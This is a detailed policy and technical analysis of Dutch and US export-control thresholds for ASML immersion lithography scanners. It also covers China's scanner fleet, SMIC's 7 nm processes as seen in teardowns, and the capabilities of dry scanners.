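The 1.50 nm limit lies exactly halfway between the specifications of the NXT:2000i and the NXT:1980Di. This could be a coincidence, since 1.5 is a round number, but ASML had described the same boundary before the government published any figure.

In her March 2023 letter, Schreinemacher wrote only that the controls would cover "the most advanced" immersion lithography. ASML said the same day, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that it had received no exact definition but took the phrase to mean "critical immersion", which it had earlier defined for investors as the NXT:2000i and later systems. The overlay limit in the regulation published that June covered the same systems. Flaherty reported in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment* that ASML would need licences for the NXT:2000i and its successors.

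This is good evidence that the limit follows a division in ASML's product range, though it doesn't prove that the ministry copied ASML's classification. The limit and the classification may both reflect the improvements in the NXT:2000i, which ASML markets for high-volume production of advanced logic and DRAM. But the ministry did consult the industry while preparing the rule, and it could not have used resolution to separate the two models, because they have the same NA.

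A limit in this gap also let ASML keep selling the NXT:1980Di to makers of mature chips without a Dutch licence. Schreinemacher wrote that the government had made its choice as precisely as possible, or "surgically", to avoid needlessly disrupting supply chains and to take account of fair competition between countries. ASML said customers focused on mature nodes were "well served" by less advanced immersion tools, and it expected no material effect on its financial outlook.

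The Dutch government therefore did want to protect ordinary trade, and the 1.50 nm limit had that effect. But the evidence doesn't include a statement that officials chose the number to keep the NXT:1980Di on sale. They may instead have believed that only the newer machines mattered for advanced chips, which would fit Klever's later reference to advancing insight. Or, if Graves did ask for a ban on older DUV machines in 2022, 1.50 nm may have been as far as the Dutch government was willing to go at the time.

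Some American lawmakers no longer accept this division. The proposed Match Act would ban exports of all immersion DUV equipment to China, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). The overlay limits would then no longer affect sales there.

### Why 2.40 nm?

BIS could have covered the NXT:1980Di with an upper limit of 1.60 nm. It chose 2.40 nm, which suggests that it meant to cover other machines too. One was probably the NXT:1970Ci, which ASML named alongside the 1980i when the Dutch government adopted the band.

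ASML offered to upgrade the older model, the NXT:1970Ci, to the newer one's performance, which was a practical reason to treat the two alike. If the limit had been 1.60 nm and the older model had fallen outside it, a Chinese fab could have bought one and then tried to obtain the upgrade. A limit of 1.60 nm would also have missed Nikon's S620D, which has an overlay of about 2 nm, but this matters less because Japan already had its own control on immersion scanners.

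These points support a limit above 2 nm, but they don't explain why BIS stopped at 2.4 nm. The next ASML model is the NXT:1965Ci, at 2.5 nm. ASML describes it as designed for volume production at "sub 20 nm nodes" and says it meets the needs of double and multiple patterning. The American definition of an advanced logic chip begins at 16/14 nm, so ASML was marketing a scanner outside the band for work that could include the chips BIS wants to restrict. If BIS had wanted to cover the scanners that can help make such chips, it would have had reason to set the limit higher. It seems instead to have chosen 2.4 nm to fall just below the NXT:1965Ci.

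The possible technical origins for 2.4 nm are not convincing. With two litho-etch steps, an overlay error of 2.4 nm uses up the whole 12% tolerance at a pitch of 40 nm, the tightest metal pitch in TSMC's first 7 nm process. The industry roadmap also gives 2.4 nm as the overlay requirement for the 3 nm node, and 2.4 nm is half the older roadmap's requirement for 14 nm. At least two of these matches must be coincidences, and probably all of them are, because the three calculations are unrelated and each applies to a different node.

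The first calculation also fails for the 1.50 nm limit, because an error of that size reaches the 12% tolerance at a pitch of 25 nm, far finer than any wiring on a 16/14 nm chip. And all three calculations compare a single scanner's DCO with requirements for finished wafers, where other errors add to it.

### A property that exporters can check

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), Klever gave the clearest official reason for using technical limits at all: the government defines its controls as precisely as possible so that companies know which technical parameters require a licence. She added that the measures apply to products, whichever company makes them. Overlay suits this approach because ASML already tests and specifies it, and the result does not depend on what the customer plans to make.

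Node names are much harder to use. One commenter told BIS that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and that double patterning lets equipment intended for larger features produce smaller ones. BIS agreed and tied the term to an industry roadmap. The South China Morning Post's report on the October 2023 rule mixed up the terms, describing the controlled scanners as able to make chips "on a 45-nanometre node or less".

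Rules based on the customer's production also require the exporter to find out what a fab makes. Commenters warned BIS that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions. Companies that sell through several layers of distributors might not be able to trace their products to a fab. Several commenters asked for a list of the fabs concerned. BIS said it would add names to its Entity List as it identified them, but that exporters would still have to check buyers not on the list.

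Ease of enforcement is therefore a well-supported reason for choosing overlay rather than node names. It doesn't explain the values chosen, because a limit of 1.3 or 2.0 nm would be just as easy to check. An overlay limit is also harder to enforce than it appears, because neither government has defined how to calculate a "maximum" DCO.

### Why the United States also looked at the customer

Despite these difficulties, BIS applied a customer test to scanners in the second band. It claimed control over foreign-made scanners with little American content only if the buyer would use them to make advanced-node chips.

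BIS's October 2023 definition of such chips set limits of 16/14 nm for logic, 18 nm half-pitch for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND flash memory. BIS gave a reason only for the NAND limit. A commenter had argued that controlling the equipment served no security purpose because flash memory is so widely available. BIS replied that it had chosen 128 layers to separate chips that anyone can easily buy from those that raise security concerns.

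The customer test makes sense because fabs use the same second-band scanners for advanced and mature production, so an overlay limit cannot separate the two kinds of customer. ASML says chipmakers use the NXT:1980Fi for "mid-critical" layers, just above the most sensitive transistor layers, in both advanced and mature nodes. Che reported in *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine* that many Chinese fabs relied on the NXT:1980Di for both kinds of production.

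This conflicts with BIS's statement elsewhere in the rule that the newly listed equipment was, "with limited exceptions", used only for advanced logic chips. That was not true of the NXT:1980Di, though it may be true of much of the specialised deposition and etching equipment BIS added at the same time. BIS accepted the point about the scanner in December 2024, when it moved the second band to an entry for equipment with legitimate uses in older production.

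BIS's treatment of other equipment shows that it was trying to spare mature production. It dropped a control on one kind of cobalt deposition machine after a commenter pointed out that fabs had used such machines to make 65 nm chips for more than a decade. For several other machines, it replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar wording to avoid restricting older production by accident. Rewording could not solve this problem for second-band scanners, so BIS needed to ask about the buyer.

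ASML understood the rule this way from the start. The day BIS released it, ASML said in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it expected the rule to apply to a limited number of advanced fabs in China. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, then told analysts that the NXT:1980Di would "in principle" fall under the restrictions, but only when fabs used it for advanced chipmaking. He said it was off limits for "a handful of fabs", but the vast majority of ASML's Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence.

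Talks with the American government apparently confirmed this reading. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), ASML said the rule restricted certain "mid critical" immersion systems at a limited number of advanced facilities. The two bands thus match ASML's product classes, with "critical" systems in the first and "mid critical" ones in the second.

The customer test may also have had a diplomatic purpose. BIS claimed control over Dutch machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict. An ally could accept this claim more easily because it covered only a few advanced fabs and was dropped for any country that adopted its own control. This is an inference, but the Netherlands adopted its own control less than a year later. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that ASML described that change as mainly administrative.

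### What the licence forecasts suggest

The Dutch ministry's forecasts give some idea of how widely it expected its controls to apply:

| | 2023 regulation | 2024 extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | First-band DUV scanners and all other listed equipment | Second-band DUV scanners |
| Licence applications at first | 24 | 9 |
| Applications a year after that | 20 | 5 |
| One-off cost to companies | €188,000 to €334,000 | €15,000 to €24,000 |
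| Extra cost a year | €20,000 to €54,000 | €15,000 to €25,000 |

In both cases the ministry wrote that very few companies made the equipment and that it was a small part of their product range. The forecasts fit the ministry's stated aim of keeping the measure narrow. They cover applications for exports to every country outside the EU, so only some of those would be for China.

But the number of applications doesn't show how many scanners they cover. ASML's January 2024 statement refers to a single licence for shipments of both the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i in 2023. When the Dutch government partly revoked it, this affected "a small number of customers in China", so one licence had covered two models and several buyers. Five applications a year could therefore cover a large share of ASML's second-band exports.

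## What have Chinese fabs made with the immersion scanners they already own?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, has sold three generations of 7 nm chips made without EUV. The newest has slightly more transistors per square millimetre than N6, a TSMC process that uses EUV. Nearly four in five of the immersion scanners delivered to China belong to the NXT:1980i family, which is in the second band. But Chinese fabs also have some first-band scanners, so SMIC's chips don't prove what second-band machines can do alone.

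### How many immersion scanners China has

The most detailed estimate comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), an organisation that wants a complete ban on immersion exports to China. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported the total in October. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) breaks down the 343 machines, which reached China between 2012 and early 2026:

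| Model | Machines | Share | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NXT:1980i family | 270 | 79% | Second |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 6% | First |
| NXT:2000i | 6 | 2% | First |
| Other models (the remainder) | 45 | 13% | Unknown |

The rest are probably mostly older scanners, but could include a few NXT:2100i machines, because ASML had a licence covering that model in 2023. CTS counted deliveries, and it is unclear how many machines still run. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), apparently the same engineer as ChinaTalk's Lithos Graphien, puts the number in operation at about 350 and their value at more than $25 billion.

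Chinese companies bought most of their NXT:1980i machines recently. CTS estimates that they bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total, or about €65 million each. They had bought only about 91 before 2024, and these were shared among all the country's fabs. SMIC was already selling chips from its first two 7 nm processes by then, so it must have developed them with only part of today's fleet.

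ASML's published accounts can't confirm the CTS figures, but two other sources support the one for 2024. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, also estimates close to 90 immersion scanners. It multiplies the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide by 70%, its figure for China's share of ASML's immersion sales that year. A US congressional investigation had better data, because ASML supplied figures. According to its report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, ASML sold a majority of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, which would be at least 65 of the 129.

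ASML's head of China told TMTPost (2023) that the country had almost 1,400 ASML machines of all kinds in November 2023. By the CTS estimate, at most about 164 of those, or roughly one in eight, were immersion scanners. A circulating figure of 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 came from a mistranslation. ASML explained in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) that 600 was the number it wanted to be able to build each year for the whole world.

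It is harder to say which fabs have the machines. WinFuture attributes them to Chinese chipmakers as a group. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, also run memory fabs in China, so deliveries to the country may include machines that no Chinese company owns. SMIC has been able to buy foreign equipment. The US government put it on the Entity List in 2020, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS kept granting licences for sales to it.

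### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC has not published a roadmap for these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns. Analysts buy a phone or another product, remove the chip, cut thin slices from it and measure the layers under an electron microscope. They can then compare each layer's pitch with the limits of single, double and quadruple patterning.

SMIC calls the three processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping N+1 chips. They were small Bitcoin-mining processors, which showed that SMIC could print the pattern but little about whether it could make large, complex chips in volume.

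SMIC's N+2 process was a stronger test. Hutcheson recalls in *The Chip Insider®* that in September 2023 the teardown company TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Huawei smartphone. Huawei had designed the chip, the Kirin 9000S, to replace one that TSMC had made for it on a 5 nm process. Huawei then released two more phone chips made on N+2, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

SMIC then used its N+3 process to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Before the teardown, observers had guessed that the chip used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2.

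Six months later, SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which compares the Kirin 9030 with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. In the table, M0 is the lowest layer of wiring, inside the cells (the small blocks from which designers assemble a chip), and M1 to M3 are the layers above it. The N+2 pitches marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

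| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Likely patterning on N+3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate pitch | About 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | |
| Fin pitch | | 30 to 32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP |
| M0 pitch | About 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm | SAQP |
| M1 pitch | About 42 nm | 38 nm | About 57 nm | SADP |
| M2 pitch | About 42 nm | 40 nm | About 40 nm | SADP |
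| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | About 40 nm | |

These pitches closely follow the resolution limit of an immersion scanner. The next wiring layers, M4 to M6, have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, just above the practical limit for one exposure. M1 and M2 are at or just above 38 nm, where doubling stops working. M0 is below that limit, so SMIC needed quadruple patterning. The M0 wires alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with lines formed on the sides of different spacers. For the fins, Ahmad and Wagner compared the spacing in the processor cores with that in a memory block. Both fit a single grid of about 32 nm, which SMIC could make by printing lines at a pitch of 128 nm and quadrupling them.

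The layers with the finest final pitch are therefore not the hardest to print. The scanner prints M0 at four times its final pitch, or 130 nm, and the fins at 128 nm. For M1 it has to print a pitch of 76 nm, the finest that ASML specifies.

N+3 has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5% more than the 107.7 million of N6, the closest foreign process by this measure. Ahmad and Wagner calculated both figures from the dimensions of two common circuits, so the figures describe what the processes allow, not the average density of a whole chip. N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, although its M0 pitch is finer than the 36 nm of Intel's newest processors, which use 18A. The M0 pitch alone would therefore make N+3 seem more advanced than its density does. 18A frees space on the front of the chip by moving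 the power wiring to the back.

Part of SMIC's progress comes from design changes rather than finer printing. N+3 has two fins per transistor, places the electrical contact directly above the active part of the gate, and leaves one gate pitch between neighbouring cells where older designs left two. N6 shares these features except the contact placement. SMIC also fitted five M0 wires between the power lines of each N+3 cell, compared with four on N+2 and N6, so its record M0 pitch is partly due to a layout choice.

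The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's main core in integer calculations while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap both to the older class of process and to Huawei's core designs, so the gap can't be used to measure SMIC's lithography. They found some signs of difficulty in the process, such as M0 trenches that narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 and M2. But SMIC's fins are taller, narrower and less rounded than TSMC's, which suggests that its etching is good.

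No teardown has yet found a successor to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a possible N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to reduce the M2 pitch to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning on another layer. It would also need a gate pitch of 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. They think each step is plausible alone, but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3.

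### Yield

A teardown shows that a chip works, but not how many faulty ones the fab threw away. The public yield figures for SMIC are all outside estimates, and they differ widely.

Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process, which they describe as still in development, has yields as low as 20% and costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent. SemiAnalysis is more favourable about 7 nm. It puts the defect density near 0.14 (presumably per square centimetre, the usual industry unit), around double that of TSMC's N5 and N6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

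A simple model makes the two estimates comparable. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, then:

yield = e^(−chip area × defect density)

The Kirin 9030 has an area of about 140 mm². An AI accelerator chip can be several times larger, and the table uses 600 mm² as an example.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.07 per cm² | Yield at 0.14 per cm² | Defect density that gives a 20% yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
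| 140 mm² | 91% | 82% | 1.15 per cm² |
| 600 mm² | 66% | 43% | 0.27 per cm² |

A 20% yield on a phone chip would imply a defect density about eight times SemiAnalysis's estimate. On a large AI chip, it would imply only about twice the estimate, which is believable for a newer process with more exposures. A yield figure for SMIC therefore means little without the chip's size and the name of the process. The model leaves out both chips that work but run too slowly and faults that recur in the same place on every wafer. It also leaves out the ability of some designs to switch off a faulty core, which would raise the usable yield.

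Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who studied the N+3 chip, expects "significant yield challenges" because of the very fine metal pitches, according to a statement in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. He didn't give a number.

### Volume

Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies for AI accelerators in 2026, and Fedasiuk and Torres think China's scanners can almost certainly print them. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one accelerator can contain several. They estimate that the roughly 90 scanners bought in 2024 could alone support the production of several million 7 nm wafers.

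That estimate is a theoretical ceiling. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner running nonstop makes 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 scanners make about 216 million. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and assume that about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each, which comes to between 90 and 120 exposures per wafer. If immersion scanners printed every layer, the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year. The total would be higher if dry scanners printed the easier layers, and lower once maintenance and repeated exposures are included.

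Huawei's target needs far less than that. A wafer holds about 90 dies of 600 mm², so at a yield of 20% it provides 18 good ones. Huawei would need about 89,000 wafers for 1.6 million dies, which would take roughly 10 million exposures. In theory, four or five scanners could do this. Even if real production took ten times as many, it would use only a small part of the fleet.

The number of scanners is therefore unlikely to limit Huawei's supply of AI chips. Yield, other equipment, and the supply of memory and packaging are more likely limits. Fedasiuk and Torres also name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, but consider logic production the most important one.

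Huawei's accelerator sales are a poor guide to SMIC's output. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, but Fedasiuk and Torres write that most contained dies from stockpiled wafers that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. They estimate China's current production at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

SMIC may not remain the only producer. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker, because the government told it to.

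### Memory chips

Some versions of the phone with the Kirin 9030 also contain DRAM from CXMT, a Chinese memory company. Ahmad and Wagner dated one of these packages to November 2025. They measured its dies with X-rays and found them consistent with CXMT's G4 process, which stores about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre. They consider G4 roughly equivalent to the generation that other manufacturers call 1z. Other versions use Samsung DRAM from the next generation, 1a, which has been in volume production since 2022.

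CXMT's G4 chip has a density of about 0.32 gigabits per square millimetre, the unit used in the American rules. This is above the limit of 0.288, so G4 is an advanced-node chip under the December 2024 definition.

DRAM manufacturers increase density largely by making the cells smaller, so lithography matters a great deal. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that the leading companies are replacing some multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because it costs less (quoted in Tom's Hardware). CXMT can't do the same, so it will need more immersion exposures for each new generation. G4 shows that Chinese DRAM production has passed the American limit without EUV, but the measurements don't show which scanners were used or what their overlay was.

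Flash memory is a weaker test of the thresholds because YMTC, China's main producer, can increase a chip's storage by stacking more layers of cells. Its progress depends more on etching deep, narrow holes through the stack than on overlay of 1.5 or 2.4 nm.

### Which scanners printed the chips?

People familiar with Chinese production told the Financial Times that fabs rely on older machines such as the NXT:1980i, and Fudzilla, citing the same report, says these machines can make 7 nm chips. The history of the technology supports this, since TSMC and Intel developed similar processes before ASML had shipped any first-band scanner, and the pitches of N+2 are close to those of TSMC's first 7 nm process.

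For N+3 the foreign precedent is less exact, because its M0 pitch is finer than the 36 nm that Intel reached without EUV. The industry roadmap's overlay requirement, 20% of the metal half-pitch, gives an idea of how much the scanner matters. At a pitch of 32.5 nm it comes to 3.25 nm on the finished wafer. If the other errors are independent of the scanner's DCO, each machine leaves this much room for them:

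| Scanner | DCO | Room for other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NXT:2050i, first band | 1.0 nm | 3.1 nm |
| NXT:2000i, first band | 1.4 nm | 2.9 nm |
| NXT:1980Di, second band | 1.6 nm | 2.8 nm |
| A machine at the upper limit of the second band | 2.40 nm | 2.2 nm |

The two models on either side of the 1.50 nm threshold differ by only about 0.1 nm. If N+3 works on an NXT:2000i, it would probably work on an NXT:1980Di too, with a slightly lower yield. A machine at 2.40 nm would leave about a fifth less room than the NXT:1980Di, and SMIC's chips provide no evidence that it would be good enough.

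This calculation makes it plausible that SMIC used only second-band scanners, but the teardowns can't confirm it. ASML's modern immersion scanners all have the same NA, so an M1 pitch of 38 nm isn't enough to determine which model printed it or how accurately the machine placed the next layer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks, but even that doesn't identify the scanner.

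The 28 first-band scanners in the CTS estimate are also enough to affect 7 nm production, because a fab can reserve its best machines for the few layers that need them and print the rest on older ones. At 295 wafers an hour, the 22 NXT:2050i machines could in theory make 57 million exposures a year, more than five times what Huawei's target for 2026 requires. If SMIC has even a few of them, they could print the critical layers of a large share of its 7 nm wafers.

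According to 3DTested, SMIC runs these processes on equipment bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools. The pre-2022 purchases could include first-band machines, because ASML had been shipping the NXT:2000i since 2018 and the Dutch licence requirement came only in September 2023.

If a fab prints one layer on an NXT:2050i and the next on an NXT:1980i, the chip depends on matched-machine overlay, while the legal limits apply to overlay between layers printed on the same machine. A chip from such a fab would therefore not show what scanners in either band can do on their own. A fab known to have no first-band scanners would provide better evidence. Hua Hong could be that fab if it starts producing N+3 and its scanner models become public.

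### Reported upgrades to older scanners

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved their ASML scanners with parts from other suppliers. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists the article under 19 December, by Eleanor Olcott. Many other publications describe the report, including OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* and CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026). They aren't independent confirmation, because they all rely on the same article and its unnamed sources.

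The fullest account is *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, from Tom's Hardware. Over the preceding year, several advanced fabs, including some of SMIC's, reportedly obtained wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on the secondary market. Some of these parts came from dismantled scanners outside China, and independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them. ASML is allowed to maintain the scanners, but it faces restrictions on upgrades that would substantially improve them.

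The sources claimed better overlay, stability and output, but the published accounts include no measurements. The claim is technically reasonable, since ASML improved its own models partly with better stages and sensors. New parts can also restore performance lost through wear. For example, they could bring an NXT:1980i whose overlay has drifted to 2 nm back to 1.6 nm, a considerable improvement that doesn't exceed the scanner's original specification.

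New stages and sensors could increase the number of working chips a scanner produces, though they would not give it finer resolution. In Mack and Adel's example of a 5 nm process, reducing the scanner's overlay from 1.6 to 1.4 nm lowers the rate of incomplete cuts from about 0.5 to 0.2 per billion. If each chip had 100 million cuts, the share of chips with at least one incomplete cut would fall from about 5% to 2%. The gain would be larger for a scanner that started further from its specification.

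Good parts may not be enough without ASML's knowledge of the machine. @lithos_graphein writes that the scanners generate data that ASML uses to develop its machines but that the fabs running them cannot see. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work on site. SMIC has therefore achieved its results so far while it still had access to ASML's support.

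The upgrades also make it harder to use Chinese chips as a test of the two bands. The overlay of an NXT:1980i needs to improve by only 0.1 nm to reach the 1.50 nm threshold. If some fabs have done this, they are making chips with first-band overlay on machines that ASML sold as second-band models.

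## What can China still buy, and what can those machines make?

Dry scanners are the only new scanners ASML can ship to China without a licence under the Dutch or EU equipment lists. In one exposure they can print the densest layers of chips down to about the 65 nm node, and advanced fabs use them for many coarser layers. For finer layers, Chinese fabs depend on three other kinds of scanner: second-band immersion scanners shipped under a Dutch licence, used immersion scanners whose overlay is too poor to put them in either band, and the first few machines from a Chinese manufacturer.

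### ASML's dry scanners

ASML sells dry scanners in three wavelengths. The 365 nm machines use a mercury lamp whose light lies outside the deep ultraviolet, but ASML lists them with its DUV systems. All the dry models fail the 45 nm resolution test.

| Model | Light | Maximum NA | Specified resolution | Overlay | Wafers an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XT:1460K | 193 nm | 0.93 | 65 nm, or 57 nm with polarised light | 3.5 nm single-machine, 5 nm matched-machine | 205 |
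| NXT:1470 | 193 nm | 0.93 | None found; same NA as the XT:1460K | Better than 4.5 nm on products | Over 300 |
| NXT:870 | 248 nm | 0.80 | 110 nm | 7.5 nm matched-machine | 330 |
| NXT:870B | 248 nm | None found | As on the NXT:870 | As on the NXT:870 | 400 |
| XT:860N | 248 nm | 0.80 | 110 nm | None found | 260 |
| XT:400M | 365 nm | 0.65 on its predecessor | 220 nm with an optional part | 20 nm | More than its predecessor's 230 |
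| XT:260 | 365 nm | 0.35 | None found | None found | 270 |

The NXT:870B is the fastest. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870B*, small devices push against the mask to stop it slipping at the higher speed, which keeps overlay at the level of the older NXT:870. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870* gives that level as 7.5 nm or less, measured against a reference wafer. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N*, that scanner also takes 200 mm wafers, the size that many older fabs use.

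ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L DUV lithography system* gives a standard resolution of 350 nm at a wavelength of 365 nm. Ring-shaped illumination improves this to 280 nm, and an optional part improves it to 220 nm. ASML offers the same option on the successor, the XT:400M. The scanner in ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four and delivers a large dose of light, which suits the thick resists used in chip packaging.

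A 193 nm dry scanner can print dense lines at a pitch of 114 to 130 nm at best. The tightest wires on a typical 65 nm logic chip repeat about every 210 nm, so the scanner can print them in one exposure. A 248 nm scanner with a resolution of 110 nm prints a pitch of 220 nm, roughly what the 130 nm node and older ones need. The 365 nm scanners reach a pitch of 440 nm at best, enough for the 350 and 250 nm nodes of the 1990s. Fabs still make power chips, microcontrollers and sensors on many of these old processes.

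### Intel's dry 45 nm process

Intel's 45 nm process, which went into production in 2007, is the best-known case of a chipmaker extending dry 193 nm lithography to a smaller node. ASML had designed an immersion scanner, the XT:1700i, for this node, but Intel kept its dry scanners and added a second mask for the transistor gates.

The tightest gate pitch was 160 nm, a half-pitch of 80 nm. For a lens with an NA of 0.93, this gives:

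k1 = 80 × 0.93 / 193 = 0.39

That is well above the limit of 0.25, so a dry scanner could print the lines in one exposure. The line ends were harder. A short line prints with rounded ends that pull back from their intended position, and designers have to leave wide gaps between them, which makes memory cells larger. Intel divided the work between two masks:

1. The first printed long parallel lines without any breaks, at a few permitted pitches.
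2. The second printed openings where the fab then cut the lines.

The cut lines had square ends that could sit close together. Intel's double patterning therefore improved the shapes without making the pitch any finer.

Intel's next process, at 32 nm, had a gate pitch of 112.5 nm. Printing it dry in one exposure would have required a k1 of 0.27, at the practical limit, and Intel switched to immersion for the critical layers. The finest pitch ASML specifies for the XT:1460K today is slightly coarser, at 114 nm.

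### Going further without water

A fab with only dry scanners could use self-aligned patterning to reach smaller pitches. Doubling would reduce a 114 nm pitch to 57 nm, and quadrupling would reduce it to about 29 nm. The next table compares what dry and immersion scanners would need to make some of the layers in earlier generations of chip technology and in N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm process.

| Layer | Pitch | Immersion | Dry, 193 nm |
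| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tightest metal, 28 nm node | 90 nm | One exposure | Doubling |
| M4 to M6 on N+3 | 80 to 82 nm | One exposure | Doubling |
| Tightest metal, 14 nm node | 52 to 64 nm | Doubling | Doubling to 57 nm, then quadrupling |
| M1 and M2 on N+3 | 38 to 40 nm | Doubling | Quadrupling |
| M0 on N+3 | 32.5 nm | Quadrupling | Quadrupling |

Judged by pitch alone, dry scanners could make all of these lines. They could make even the finest ones the same way an immersion scanner does, because SMIC prints M0 at a 130 nm pitch and then uses deposition and etching to produce the finer lines.

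The cuts and vias are a bigger obstacle. If the single-exposure limit for holes scales with the NA, it rises from about 100 nm with immersion to about 148 nm with a dry lens. The number of masks grows with the inverse square of the pitch, so a dry scanner needs about 2.1 times as many for the same dense grid. At a 51 nm pitch, the estimate rises from four masks to eight or nine. The wiring also gets more expensive because layers that now take one exposure need spacers and cut masks of their own, and every extra step can add defects.

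Overlay makes this harder on ASML's dry machines. The industry roadmap allows a total overlay error of 4.8 nm at the 14 nm node and 3.6 nm at 7 nm. ASML's XT:1460K has a single-machine overlay of 3.5 nm. If the other errors are independent of the scanner's, they add in quadrature, so they can total 3.3 nm at the 14 nm node but only 0.8 nm at 7 nm.

Dry scanners can have good overlay, however. Nikon specifies 2 nm or less on a single machine for its dry 193 nm S322F, and down to 2.5 nm for its 248 nm S220D. The S322F has the overlay of a second-band scanner, and would leave 3.0 nm for other errors at the 7 nm node. Because it is a dry machine, the Dutch and American scanner entries don't cover it, and apparently the Japanese one doesn't either. A Chinese fab making advanced logic with dry scanners could therefore get good overlay, but would still need the extra masks for holes. No company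 is known to have made 14 or 7 nm logic this way.

### Dry scanners in advanced fabs

Advanced fabs buy dry scanners because most layers of a chip are much coarser than its densest ones. ASML says that one or two complicated layers may need EUV and that older technology such as dry scanners can often print the rest. That claim comes from sales material and probably overstates the share of dry layers. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, immersion scanners perform most of the patterning steps on TSMC's 3 nm chips.

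I found no published count of dry and immersion layers in a 7 nm process, but figures from Fedasiuk and Torres set an upper limit on the share of exposures that dry scanners could make. In their count, the dozen critical layers take 24 to 48 exposures and the other layers take about 68. If dry scanners printed all the other layers, they would make 59 to 74% of all exposures. The real share is lower, because layers such as M4 to M6 on N+3 need only one exposure but are too fine for a dry lens.

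Dry scanners also free immersion scanners for the layers that only they can print. If a fleet of NXT:1980i machines printed only the dozen critical layers of a 7 nm chip instead of every layer, it could in theory expose two to four times as many wafers. This is again an upper limit, but unrestricted dry scanners do raise the output of licensed immersion machines.

Both manufacturers design their dry scanners to work alongside immersion ones. ASML says that building the NXT:870B on its immersion platform improves the alignment between layers printed on the two types of scanner. Nikon also bases its newest dry 193 nm model, the S333F, on its immersion platform. The S333F has an NA of 0.92 and prints at least 300 wafers an hour, and Nikon markets it for "cutting-edge logic" and DRAM.

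Even a 365 nm scanner is useful for making 3D NAND flash memory. The memory cells lie in a tall stack of layers, and each layer needs its own electrical contact. The fab etches the edge of the stack into a staircase, which leaves a shelf of every layer uncovered from above. The shelves are so wide that resolution hardly matters, and ASML offers a 20 nm overlay package on the XT:400L for these staircase exposures. The older machines achieved 20 nm overlay only away from the wafer's edge. The XT:400M can achieve it across the whole wafer, which gives the fab more usable chips.

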